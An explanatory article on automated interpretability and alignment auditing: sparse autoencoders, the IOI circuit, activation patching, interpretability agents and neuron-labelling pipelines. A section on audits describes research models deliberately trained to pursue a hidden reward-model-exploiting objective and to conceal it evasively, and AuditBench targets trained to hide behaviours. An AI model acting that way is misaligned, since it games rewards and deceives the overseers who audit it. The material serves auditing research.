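# How much autonomy automated interpretability and model-auditing agents use

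## How researchers look inside a language model and audit it

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. A large language model has far more parts than people can examine by hand, so researchers now give some of the work to other language models. This is called automated interpretability. In the related practice of model auditing, auditors search a model for behaviour or objectives that its developers did not intend or do not know about.

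A language model can do such work in two ways. It can read prepared evidence about one part of the target model (the model under study) and write a label for that part once. Or it can investigate by proposing an explanation, choosing an experiment, reading the result and revising. Writing a label in one pass takes little compute but leaves any testing of the label for later. Investigation takes more. The system in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) made on average 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds for every component it analysed. Investigation also has its own risks. The model may choose poor experiments, or it may reach an already published answer from memory or by an informed guess while the experiments contribute little. Researchers have begun to test whether interpretability needs investigation, and how much of their freedom the investigating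 systems use in practice, by running both approaches on the same components.

### Inside the target model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For example, the natural continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave" and John is the subject. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out much of how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, performs the task. Researchers still use it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) does so because the answer is a single token, the wording varies in controlled ways, and the model gets some prompts right and others wrong.

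GPT-2 small turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through 12 layers. The numbers a model computes along the way are called activations. They change with the prompt, while the model's weights stay fixed after training. Each token position has a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds its result to.

Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Attention heads move information between positions, so a head working at the last word can fetch information from the position of "Mary". GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer. The MLP layer works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, which each take a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a fixed nonlinear function. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its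 vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability.

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject in 99.3% of 100,000 IOI sentences. The average gap was 3.56 logits, which makes the indirect object about 35 times as probable as the subject. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* puts accuracy at only about 80%, probably because it counts an answer as correct only if the indirect object scores above every other token in the vocabulary, not just the other name.

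### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

Explaining a network neuron by neuron is difficult because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that attention heads have the same problem. Some neurons have a single meaning, and according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), they can occur in the same layer as polysemantic ones.

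The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than a layer has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. A layer of 512 neurons can have only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. The overlaps between these directions cause interference, so superposition helps only when concepts are sparse, with few active at once, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, though. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) lists other possible causes, such as a set of directions that happens to lie at an angle to the neurons.

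A direction that appears to stand for one concept is a feature. (Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has no satisfying formal definition.) To find features, researchers record many activations from the target model and train a second, much smaller network on them, a sparse autoencoder. Write $x$ for one recorded list of activations. The autoencoder's first layer computes a strength for each feature $i$:

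$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. The second layer tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up the feature directions $d_i$, each in proportion to its strength:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small on average:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

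The left-hand term penalises a bad reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises total feature activity, which pushes most strengths to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this version on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The paper's largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature was active on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text.

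The method loses a good deal of information. The reconstructions of Templeton and colleagues captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% may have been lost. About 65% of the features in their largest autoencoder never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from 16 million features, which made its predictions only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Han, Xu and colleagues report in *SAGE* (2025) that many features still respond to several distinct patterns.

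Training also leaves the features without names. Someone has to read the texts on which a feature is most active and describe what they have in common. An autoencoder with 16,000 features needs 16,000 such descriptions, so researchers commonly give this job to a language model. They score each description by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other text. Some check is necessary because, as Sharkey and colleagues note, strongly activating examples often yield plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions.

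### Circuits

Naming a feature explains little about how the model gets from the sentence to "Mary". When Anthropic announced the Claude 3 Sonnet features in 2024, it said that knowing which representations a model has does not show how the model uses them, and that researchers still had to find the circuits to learn that. In a graph of the model, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, a circuit is the part that carries out a given task.

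For IOI a simple procedure is enough. List the names so far (Mary, John, John), drop the name that occurs twice, output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found attention heads that match each step:

- Duplicate-token heads work at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) work at the end of the sentence. They pick up that signal and turn later heads away from "John".
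- Name-mover heads, also at the end of the sentence, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The circuit has 26 heads, including some supporting ones. The researchers found it by working backwards, looking first for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. Each search therefore depended on the results of the previous one.

To check the result, they switched off every attention head outside the circuit by replacing its output with an average value. The circuit alone kept 87% of the original logit difference. But when they switched off all the name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over the copying. Even with the backups included, a deliberate search for bad cases found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole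 model very differently. The best-known circuit in the field is therefore incomplete, which matters when later work treats it as the correct answer.

### Four tools

**Reading attention patterns.** For one head at one token position, the attention pattern is a set of weights over the tokens up to that point, adding up to one. The researcher runs a prompt and looks at which tokens get the most weight. At the end of IOI sentences, the name movers put an average weight of 0.59 on the indirect object. Attention patterns are a good source of hypotheses but are not enough on their own, because they show where a head reads from, not what it writes. Sharkey and colleagues also cite research in which attention patterns proved misleading.

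The **logit lens** converts the residual stream after a middle layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the final one. In the IOI sentence, this can show at which layer "Mary" overtakes "John". Wang and colleagues used a similar method on single heads. They computed what each name mover would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The lens captures only a component's direct effect on the output, so it can easily miss an S-inhibition head, which acts by changing where the name movers attend.

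**Activation patching** is an intervention in which the researcher changes something inside the model and measures the effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the following procedure, applied here to the IOI example.

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, say the original and a version in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer becomes "John".
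2. Choose a component, such as one name-mover head.
3. Run the model on the altered prompt and save that head's output.
4. Run the model on the original prompt, overwrite the head's output with the saved one and let the later layers compute as usual.
5. Measure how far the logits for "Mary" and "John" have moved.
6. Repeat for the other components.

A large change means that the head carries information about whatever differs between the prompts. The result gives no information about what the prompts share, so the choice of altered prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Exchanging giver and receiver, as above, traces the identity and position of the indirect object, while putting in new names traces where the model represents the names themselves. An agent can choose the altered prompt itself, whereas in a one-pass system someone else has chosen it beforehand.

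The direction of patching also matters. Patching from a prompt where the behaviour fails into one where it works tests whether a component is necessary, and patching the other way tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. Backup heads make the results harder to interpret because they hide part of the damage. In one case Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss.

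In **steering**, the researcher strengthens or weakens a feature while the model writes and watches how the text changes. When Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature and asked Claude about its physical form, the reply was "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Such a result is evidence that the feature can affect the output and doesn't merely accompany a topic, but not that it affects ordinary replies. Anthropic also found a feature for sycophantic praise, and cautioned that its presence means only that Claude could be sycophantic.

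### Audits and models with planted behaviours

An audit starts with the whole model, often without a particular component in mind. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) defines an alignment audit as a systematic investigation into whether a model is pursuing hidden objectives. The concern is that a model can give the right answers for the wrong reasons and so pass tests of its visible behaviour. Auditors can use black-box tools, which need only the model's inputs and outputs (talking to it, for instance), and white-box tools such as the four above, which read or change its internals.

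If an auditor examines an ordinary model and reports nothing suspicious, researchers cannot tell whether there was nothing to find or the auditor missed it. To test auditors, researchers therefore train a model to have a particular behaviour or objective, without telling the auditors what it is, and grade the auditors' reports against it.

Anthropic's example shows how much work this takes. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, might make. One was giving a high score to any recipe containing chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 errors and trained it to exploit 47. The model then exploited the other five too, so the researchers describe it as having a single objective, high reward-model scores, rather than 47 separate habits. It readily admitted this objective at first, so they also trained it never to do so.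 The resulting model might add chocolate to an omelette recipe and give an evasive reason for it. Anthropic used the model in an auditing game with teams of human investigators.

White-box tools did help explain why the model added chocolate to an omelette recipe. The researchers found that some of the features active while it wrote the recipe were about reward-model errors. They switched these features on and off and established that they caused the model to add the chocolate. Planted objectives may still be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. A small set of training documents explained everything wrong with this model, and Anthropic warns that auditors cannot expect that in real cases.

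### Language models as agents

All of this work requires deciding which experiment to run next. An agent is a language model that makes these decisions itself, over several steps, by calling tools. The agent produces only text, so a surrounding program, called the scaffold, reads each request, runs the experiment on the target model and returns the result as text.

Haklay and colleagues built a system whose tasks include IOI. A person supplies the task, sample prompts and a list of the heads in the circuit. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, examines one head at a time, starting with attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten prompts. In each round it reads the latest results, writes down three to five hypotheses and requests further experiments, for which it can write its own prompts. For example, to find out whether a head's behaviour was specific to giving, it wrote a sentence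 about Sarah and Michael in the park that ends "Sarah talked to". The run stops when the agent returns a final hypothesis and requests no more experiments. In the one-pass version, the same language model receives attention patterns, logit-lens results and patching results from randomly drawn prompts all at once, and writes its description of the head straight away.

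## What autonomy means in an investigating system

Haklay and colleagues place automated interpretability systems on a scale of increasing autonomy, from one-pass workflows to "fully autonomous interpretability agents". Their own agent shows why a single scale is too coarse. The agent decides when to stop investigating an attention head, but it doesn't choose the head, and its instructions require it to run activation patching whether or not it sees a reason to. Anyone who claims that interpretability needs autonomous systems therefore needs to specify which decisions those systems must make.

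### Six choices

An investigation involves at least six choices, and a different person or program can make each one:

- the question, meaning what to explain or look for
- the hypothesis
- the experiment
- the reading of the result
- the revision, meaning what to change in the hypothesis afterwards
- the stopping point

People still choose the question. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes HYVE, which, like the system of Haklay and colleagues, is given one component of a known circuit at a time. The tests mainly used small models built so that each component's role is known. The question can be much broader. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a whole model and asked it to find the one behaviour they had secretly trained into it, so the agent had to work out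 where to look.

Language models write the hypotheses, within limits that people set. Han and colleagues, whose system SAGE explains sparse autoencoder features, ask for four hypotheses per feature, including at least one about text that should not activate it. Khan and colleagues sort components into five types, such as "indicator" and "aggregator", but show their system, HYVE, the list only after it has finished testing, so that the types don't narrow its hypotheses.

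The systems differ most in the experiments they can run. SAGE can only write a text and measure how strongly the feature responds. The agent of Haklay and colleagues picks from four tools. HYVE writes Python code and can optionally use a library of ready-made interventions. By contrast, one tool in AuditBench takes no settings. It returns the autoencoder features that are active on 50 prompts the researchers chose beforehand, so an agent that calls it chooses to look at the evidence but doesn't design the experiment.

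The same tool also does part of the interpretation. Before the agent sees any features, another language model removes those that track low-level syntax, and it also removes token positions where the active features have no common theme. Haklay and colleagues leave the interpretation to their agent but give it rules to follow. For example, if patching a component lowers the probability of the right answer, the agent should conclude that the component was helping.

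HYVE revises a hypothesis only after judging it refuted, while Haklay and colleagues' agent writes a new set of hypotheses after every round. After each test, SAGE can accept the explanation, reject it, refine it, or keep it and try a different text.

The stopping point varies just as much. Haklay and colleagues let the agent end the run. HYVE stops when a test supports its hypothesis or it runs out of attempts. In AuditBench, a program repeatedly prompts the agent to continue until the agent has written 25,000 tokens, then prompts it for ten guesses.

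### Four properties that people run together

"Agentic" can mean that a system takes many steps, adapts its steps, chooses its tools freely or pursues a goal beyond the task. A system can have some of these properties without the others.

A system can take many steps with little autonomy. A fixed pipeline can have hundreds of steps, but people set them in advance, and a language model fills in text at certain places.

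Steps are adaptive if the next experiment depends on the results so far. Write $e_t$ for the experiment at step $t$ and $r_t$ for its result. In a fixed pipeline, someone could write down $e_1, \dots, e_n$ before running anything. In an adaptive loop,

$$e_{t+1} = g(e_1, r_1, \dots, e_t, r_t)$$

where $g$ is a rule that yields different experiments for different results. The rule may be a language model's judgement or a few lines of ordinary code. To check whether a system is adaptive, change $r_t$ and see whether $e_{t+1}$ changes too.

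A system has free choice of tools when it decides which kinds of operation to run and in what order. HYVE adapts, but it always observes first, then hypothesises, then validates. Haklay and colleagues' agent can combine its tools in any order. A system could also choose its tools freely without adapting, by selecting a set of tests at the start and running them all regardless of the results.

A system with a goal beyond its task would take up questions nobody had given it. For example, an agent studying one attention head might find something odd in another and start investigating that one too, because its goal is to understand the whole model. Haklay and colleagues' agent has no such goal. An agent can choose among its tools and adapt over many steps and still be a bounded agent, meaning that someone else sets its question, available tools, budget and stopping rule.

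### Hard cases

Khan and colleagues describe ACDC, a 2023 program that finds circuits by pruning, with no language model running the search. It intervenes on connections in the target model and removes those that fail its test. When such a program tests each connection with the earlier removals still in place, the search is adaptive, because each test depends on previous results. The program has no tools to choose from and does not put a hypothesis into words.

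In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) use both a language model and a fixed algorithm to find how strongly they can steer a model before its text stops making sense. The language model judges whether each sample is coherent, and a binary search picks the next strength to try.

Evidence that experiments work better in sequence therefore does not by itself show that agents are necessary. A language model adds the ability to choose experiments that nobody has listed. ACDC tests the connections in a given graph. To test whether an IOI head responds only to people, the agent of Haklay and colleagues wrote a prompt in which a company and a client discuss terms and the company sends a proposal.

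Suppose a language model labels a feature, a program scores the label on a fixed set of texts, and the model then revises the label based on its errors. This is a fixed pipeline with feedback, because the results affect the second label but not which texts the program runs. If the model also writes new test texts in response to its errors, and the program runs them, the procedure becomes a very short adaptive loop.

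HYVE also has a weaker kind of revision. When its code crashes, it receives the error message and can try again. Khan and colleagues found that many failures came from ordinary programming mistakes, such as lists of numbers with the wrong dimensions. Fixing such a mistake reveals nothing about the target model, so it should not count as an investigative step.

A hundred one-pass runs in parallel involve many steps but no adaptation. Keeping the best of the hundred answers uses the results only to choose among them, not to decide what to run.

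Autonomy is harder to judge when an agent can order such a batch. Some of the tools in AuditBench have a second language model write 20 or 100 prompts, run all of them on the target at once and return every answer. No prompt in a batch depends on the answer to another, but the system can adapt between batches because the agent can pass on a hint about what to try next. Counting prompts doesn't show how often a system can adapt. Minder and colleagues let their agent send prompts one at a time or many at once, so a run with 50 prompts could contain 49 opportunities to change course, or none.

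An agent with the tools and permission to intervene looks like an investigator, even if it never intervenes. If it only reads the examples it received and writes an answer, it has produced a one-pass explanation. The classification therefore has to depend on what the agent did during the run, and the definitions so far are not enough for that.

### Autonomy granted and autonomy exercised

Autonomy granted is the set of choices a system is allowed to make. Autonomy exercised is the choices it makes in practice.

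Khan and colleagues provide the clearest example of a gap between what an agent can do and what it does. They compared HYVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, on 31 circuits. Both used the same language model and received the same material, but Claude Code had no prescribed order of work. Claude Code could have intervened on the target model in every case, but did so in 15. In 12 cases it only observed the model, and in the remaining four it inferred the circuit's task from the sample inputs and outputs without loading the model.

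An agent isn't necessarily at fault for leaving an option unused, since ignoring a useless tool is a good choice, and Claude Code identified the overall task as often as HYVE did. But Khan and colleagues object that Claude Code's explanations often rested on no causal test, which matters if the aim is to learn what a component does and not just to guess correctly.

The gap also appears in audits. AuditBench targets have learned to keep their behaviour secret in the usual chat format, and one tool lets the agent avoid that format by having the target continue raw text. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the agent never called this tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Agents did use another tool, which lets them write the opening words of the target's reply, but they often supplied words that the target would probably have produced anyway. A logged tool call therefore doesn't show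 that the tool helped the agent.

Logs can also make an agent look more autonomous than it is. The agent built by Haklay and colleagues ran patching experiments, but its instructions call them mandatory, so running them is little evidence of its judgement. It does use judgement in choosing the details, such as which altered prompt to write and which token position to patch. Similarly, Khan and colleagues built HYVE with a validation stage for every hypothesis, so it decides how to test a claim but not whether to test it.

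Finding out whether a result influenced what the agent did next is even harder, because an agent may write a sensible comment on a result and then run the experiment it would have run anyway. Haklay and colleagues tested something close to this on the IOI task by mixing scrambled values into the tool outputs and checking whether the final descriptions got worse. That test measures whether the conclusion depends on the evidence. To measure adaptation itself, researchers could scramble one result mid-run and compare the agent's next tool calls with those from an unaltered copy of the run.

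### Limits and steps

The table compares the limits that researchers set with what they report about the steps taken, or about the rules that determine them.

| System | Unit of work | Limit | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit agent, Haklay and colleagues | One component | The agent ends the run | 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds on average |
| HYVE, Khan and colleagues | One component | Three hypotheses; five code attempts per stage | Observes once, then repeats hypothesis and validation until a test supports the hypothesis or the attempts run out |
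| SAGE, Han and colleagues | One feature | A maximum number of turns; up to three final reviews, each with at most two or three further tests per hypothesis | Continues until it has accepted or rejected every explanation |
| Model-comparison agent, Minder and colleagues | One fine-tuned model | 0 or 5 prompts with evidence from activations; 0, 5 or 50 without it | The instructions strongly encourage the agent to use all its prompts |
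| AuditBench agent, Sheshadri and colleagues | One model with a hidden behaviour | 25,000 tokens, not counting tool outputs, then ten guesses | A program prompts the agent to continue until it reaches the limit |

These numbers can't be compared directly because they are in different units. A single call to one of the AuditBench batch tools can send 100 prompts to the target, twice the most that Minder and colleagues allow in a whole run, and the answers don't count towards the 25,000 tokens. But each prompt in the work of Minder and colleagues goes to two models, the original and a copy trained further (fine-tuned) on a narrow subject, so each one yields a comparison.

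An agent usually performs many more operations than it has opportunities to adapt. Haklay and colleagues' agent made about three tool calls per round and requested them together, so none could depend on the result of another in the same round. Its 14 or so calls therefore gave it only three or four points at which new results could change the plan, plus one at the start, when it read the results prepared for it. HYVE can run its code up to five times for the observation and, assuming each of the three validations gets its own five attempts, up to 20 times per component, but it can revise its hypothesis only twice.

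The number of steps an agent takes also doesn't show how many the task requires. The agents of Minder and colleagues and of Sheshadri and colleagues are under pressure to use up their budgets, so a long run may only reflect a large budget. The 4.5 rounds in Haklay and colleagues' system are more informative because the agent chose when to stop, but its instructions also affected that number because they required both patching and tests on new prompts.

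Minder and colleagues include a budget of zero prompts, which makes the agent a one-pass system that has to write its answer from prepared evidence. They also run the agent with the same evidence and five prompts, so they can estimate what the interaction adds while holding the language model constant.

### Three senses of "needs agentic AI"

The claim that interpretability needs agentic AI could mean that some of the work is impossible, more expensive or slower without it, and each of these meanings requires different evidence.

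Agents are indispensable only if they can answer some question that people, search programs and large one-pass batches cannot answer with the same access to the target model. Outperforming a single one-pass explanation does not show this. At least one well-known circuit did not require an agent, since Wang and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit in 2022 without one. Future circuits may be too large for people to analyse by hand, but that would show only that agents save labour or computing, unless no amount of either could replace them.

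The cost argument is easiest to see in a simple case. Suppose that every experiment has two possible outcomes, that each outcome calls for a different next experiment, and that an investigation takes four rounds. An adaptive loop runs four experiments. Someone who wanted to run everything in advance would have to cover all the branches, which takes $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15$. With $m$ outcomes and $k$ rounds, the number is

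$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots + m^{k-1} = \frac{m^k - 1}{m - 1}$$

or 1,111 experiments for ten outcomes and four rounds. The full set contains everything the adaptive loop would have found, so adapting saves experiments without making anything possible that wasn't possible before. This assumes, however, that someone can write down every branch beforehand. When the next experiment is a new sentence suggested by a surprising result, nobody may be able to, and the distinction between costlier and impossible becomes less clear.

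Agents also reduce the human labour that auditing requires. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each of 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 audits. They point out that people can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so a human version would keep needing new investigators. However, agents use a language model at every step, so a fixed pipeline that reached the same accuracy with fewer calls would be better.

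Whether an agent saves time depends on the alternative. Haklay and colleagues note that circuit analysis has typically taken several researchers a substantial amount of time, and an agent that runs the same sequence of experiments can probably finish sooner. But with enough hardware, a one-pass batch can finish before the agent has read its second result, because its experiments can run in parallel, while adaptive experiments have to wait for earlier results.

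## Labelling neurons and features in one pass

In May 2023, OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used a fixed pipeline to have GPT-4 write a short description of what each neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, responds to. Many later systems follow this pipeline. By 2025 it had become standard for both neurons and sparse autoencoder features, according to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025).

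### The 2023 pipeline

The pipeline takes every neuron through the same steps:

1. Run the target model on a large collection of texts and record the neuron's activation at each token.
2. Select the texts on which the neuron is most active. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes on the method, put the numbers at 50,000 texts and the top 20.
3. Show GPT-4 these texts with the activations and ask what the neuron responds to. The answer is the label.
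4. Give the label to GPT-4 again, this time without the activations, and have it predict the neuron's activation at every token of some test texts.
5. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The comparison in step 5 is called simulation scoring. It uses the Pearson correlation. With $a_t$ for the real activation at token $t$, $s_t$ for the predicted one, and bars for averages, the score is

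$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and a score near 0 means they are no help.

A label can score well even if it misses half of what a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron is active on the word "stop" after either "don't" or "won't" (EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, discusses a similar feature in a July 2024 post on labelling). On the six words "We don't stop won't stop ever", its activations are (0, 0, 8, 0, 6, 0). If the labelling model's label covers only the first pattern, "the word 'stop' after 'don't'", the predicted activations are (0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0). The averages are 2.33 and 1.67, the numerator is 56.7 and the denominator is 74.9, so the correlation is about 0.76. Adding more text on which both the actual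 and predicted activations are zero raises the score slightly, towards 0.80.

The opposite error, making the label too broad, lowers the score even less. If the label is "the word 'stop'", the predictions become (0, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0) and the correlation is 0.99. This label is wrong about "bus stop" and "stop sign", but the score reflects that only if the test texts include such phrases. EleutherAI therefore describes simulation scoring as biased toward recall, meaning it rewards labels for covering the cases where a neuron is active more than it penalises them for covering too much.

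Most of the 2023 labels were poor even by this lenient measure. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were not very interesting. Atkinson and Feucht give an average score of 0.147 for layer 10, on a mixture of strongly activating and random texts. Many neurons are polysemantic, which was part of the problem. When Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 for directions that GPT-4 could explain well, the average rose to 0.718. Some increase was expected because the search optimised the score itself, but the size of the increase suggests that single neurons were poor units to label.

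Bills and colleagues also had a stricter test, ablation scoring, in which they overwrite the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and let the target model continue. Write $D$ for how far this changes the target's output probabilities. The score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{average } D \text{ with predicted activations}}{\text{average } D \text{ with the neuron fixed at its mean}}$$

so a label gets 1 if its predictions can stand in for the neuron perfectly and 0 if they do no better than a constant. Running it is expensive. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the paper mostly relied on correlation because the two scores agreed reasonably well.

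The 2023 work already went beyond a single pass by adding a very short adaptive loop. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its own label, the researchers measured the neuron's activation on them, and GPT-4 used the results to revise the label. OpenAI reports that this increased scores but doesn't say by how much, so we can't tell whether the improvement justified the extra calls. In the announcement, OpenAI also says that its long-term aim is for models to form, test and revise hypotheses as a human researcher would.

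### Cheaper scoring for millions of features

Sparse autoencoders produced features that were better to label than neurons, but there were far more of them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) kept the outline of the 2023 pipeline and changed the parts that made it expensive. The labelling model, Llama 3.1 70b, receives 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with markers around the tokens where the feature is active and the activation strengths listed underneath. In one example from the instructions, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the label is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".

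The larger change is in the scoring. In detection scoring, a second model is given the label and a batch of five passages, and predicts yes or no for whether each passage activates the feature. For a label about the tight end position in American football, the correct answer is yes for a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and no for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. This is much less work than predicting a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that it loses little information, because a sparse feature is off nearly all the time and most of its variation is between off and on.

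When half the test passages activate the feature and half do not, the accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of activating passages accepted} + \text{share of other passages rejected})$$

Guessing scores 0.5. If the "don't stop" and "won't stop" passages are equally common, the label that covers only "don't" matches half of the activating passages and none of the others, so it scores 0.75.

A companion method, fuzzing, marks some tokens in each passage and tests whether they fit the label. It measures how well a label identifies the right words, while detection measures how well it identifies the right contexts. The two scores can differ widely. One feature was active mostly on "is" in phrases such as "This is needed because". Its label, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because it also fits "is" in many sentences where the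 feature is inactive.

The table shows the estimated cost of each step for 100,000 features, at 2024 prices and with 100 test passages per feature.

| Step | Llama 70b | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the labels | $20 | no estimate |
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens in one request | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

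A label therefore cost about 0.02 cents. Checking it by detection cost about 0.6 cents, or 29 times as much, and checking it by token-by-token simulation cost 19 cents. The cheaper form of simulation needs probabilities that the providers of the leading closed models do not release. EleutherAI measured about three seconds per label on a single graphics card, whereas the agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), which tests and revises its hypotheses, takes 10 to 15 minutes per feature.

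Paulo and colleagues compared the pipeline's median scores on more than 500 features with several baselines. For the model Gemma 2 9b, labels for features from an autoencoder with 131,000 features scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Labels for the model's neurons scored at most 0.62 and 0.59, and randomly shuffled labels scored 0.51 on both. Labels for an untrained autoencoder, whose directions are arbitrary, scored 0.55 and 0.54. As Sharkey and colleagues warned, arbitrary directions can yield plausible-sounding labels, but most of those labels score poorly on these tests.

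Improving the labelling model made little difference. Llama 70b, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human labeller scored within 0.01 of one another on fuzzing and detection, although the human did better on simulation (0.36, against 0.30 for Claude). Asking the model to reason step by step did not help either, and the benefit of extra passages levelled off at around 40. The evidence may have been the limiting factor. If so, a more capable labeller given the same passages would write much the same labels, and better labels would require different passages or tests that the pipeline does not run.

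### Which texts the labeller sees

Showing the labelling model only the passages that activate a feature most strongly tends to produce a label that is too narrow. For one feature, the top passages led Llama to describe the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Passages drawn from the whole range of activations led to a wider label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The narrow label scored 0.74 on detection and the wide one 0.93. The feature evidently had more to do with the letters than with the concept, which the top passages alone did not show.

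But sampling from the whole range can also produce a worse label. The top passages for another feature were clearly about food, often leftovers. Llama's label from the mixed sample was a vague description of prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. The label from the top passages had a detection score of 0.89, compared with 0.54 for the label from the mixed sample. Mixed sampling did slightly better on average across all features (0.77 against 0.73 on fuzzing), but no single rule suited both the buffer feature and the food feature. An agent could notice that the first label is vague and ask for stronger examples. A fixed pipeline could instead write two labels for every feature, one from each kind of sample, and keep the one with the higher score, which would probably be cheaper at a fiftieth of a cent per label.

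A feature that is never active in the collected texts gets no label. Paulo and colleagues ran Gemma on ten million tokens of web text and found that 15% of the 131,000 features were never active. With text closer to the training data, the figure fell to 1%, so the choice of text partly determined which features the pipeline could explain.

Labels can also be too broad, and testing them on random passages is a poor way to find the problem. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so a random passage is usually unrelated to the feature being tested. The label "the word 'stop'" would easily pass even if it were too broad, since few random passages contain the word. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* reports that automatic labels tend to be overly broad, and finds that sentences chosen for their similarity to the activating ones are better at exposing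 the error. Human checks have often had the same weakness. A sufficiently vague label matches all the inputs with the highest activations, and according to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), most existing evaluations of neuron labels check only those inputs.

EleutherAI tested labels more directly by giving a language model only the label and having it write ten new texts that should activate the feature. For a significant fraction of 300 labels, none of the ten texts activated the feature. EleutherAI suggests that the labels may leave out necessary context or that the model may not have been good enough at writing the texts.

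### Texts that should activate a feature but don't

A label based only on the texts that activate a feature can be too broad. If all of those texts are harmful requests, the natural label is "harmful requests", but the feature may be active on only some harmful requests. In that case, anyone who used the feature to detect harmful requests would miss the rest, and could not tell this from the label.

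Tian and colleagues measured how common this is. They define a feature's sensitivity as the chance that it activates on texts similar to its known examples. For each feature, they collected 15 activating passages, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the feature. They didn't use labels, so that a bad label could not make a good feature look insensitive.

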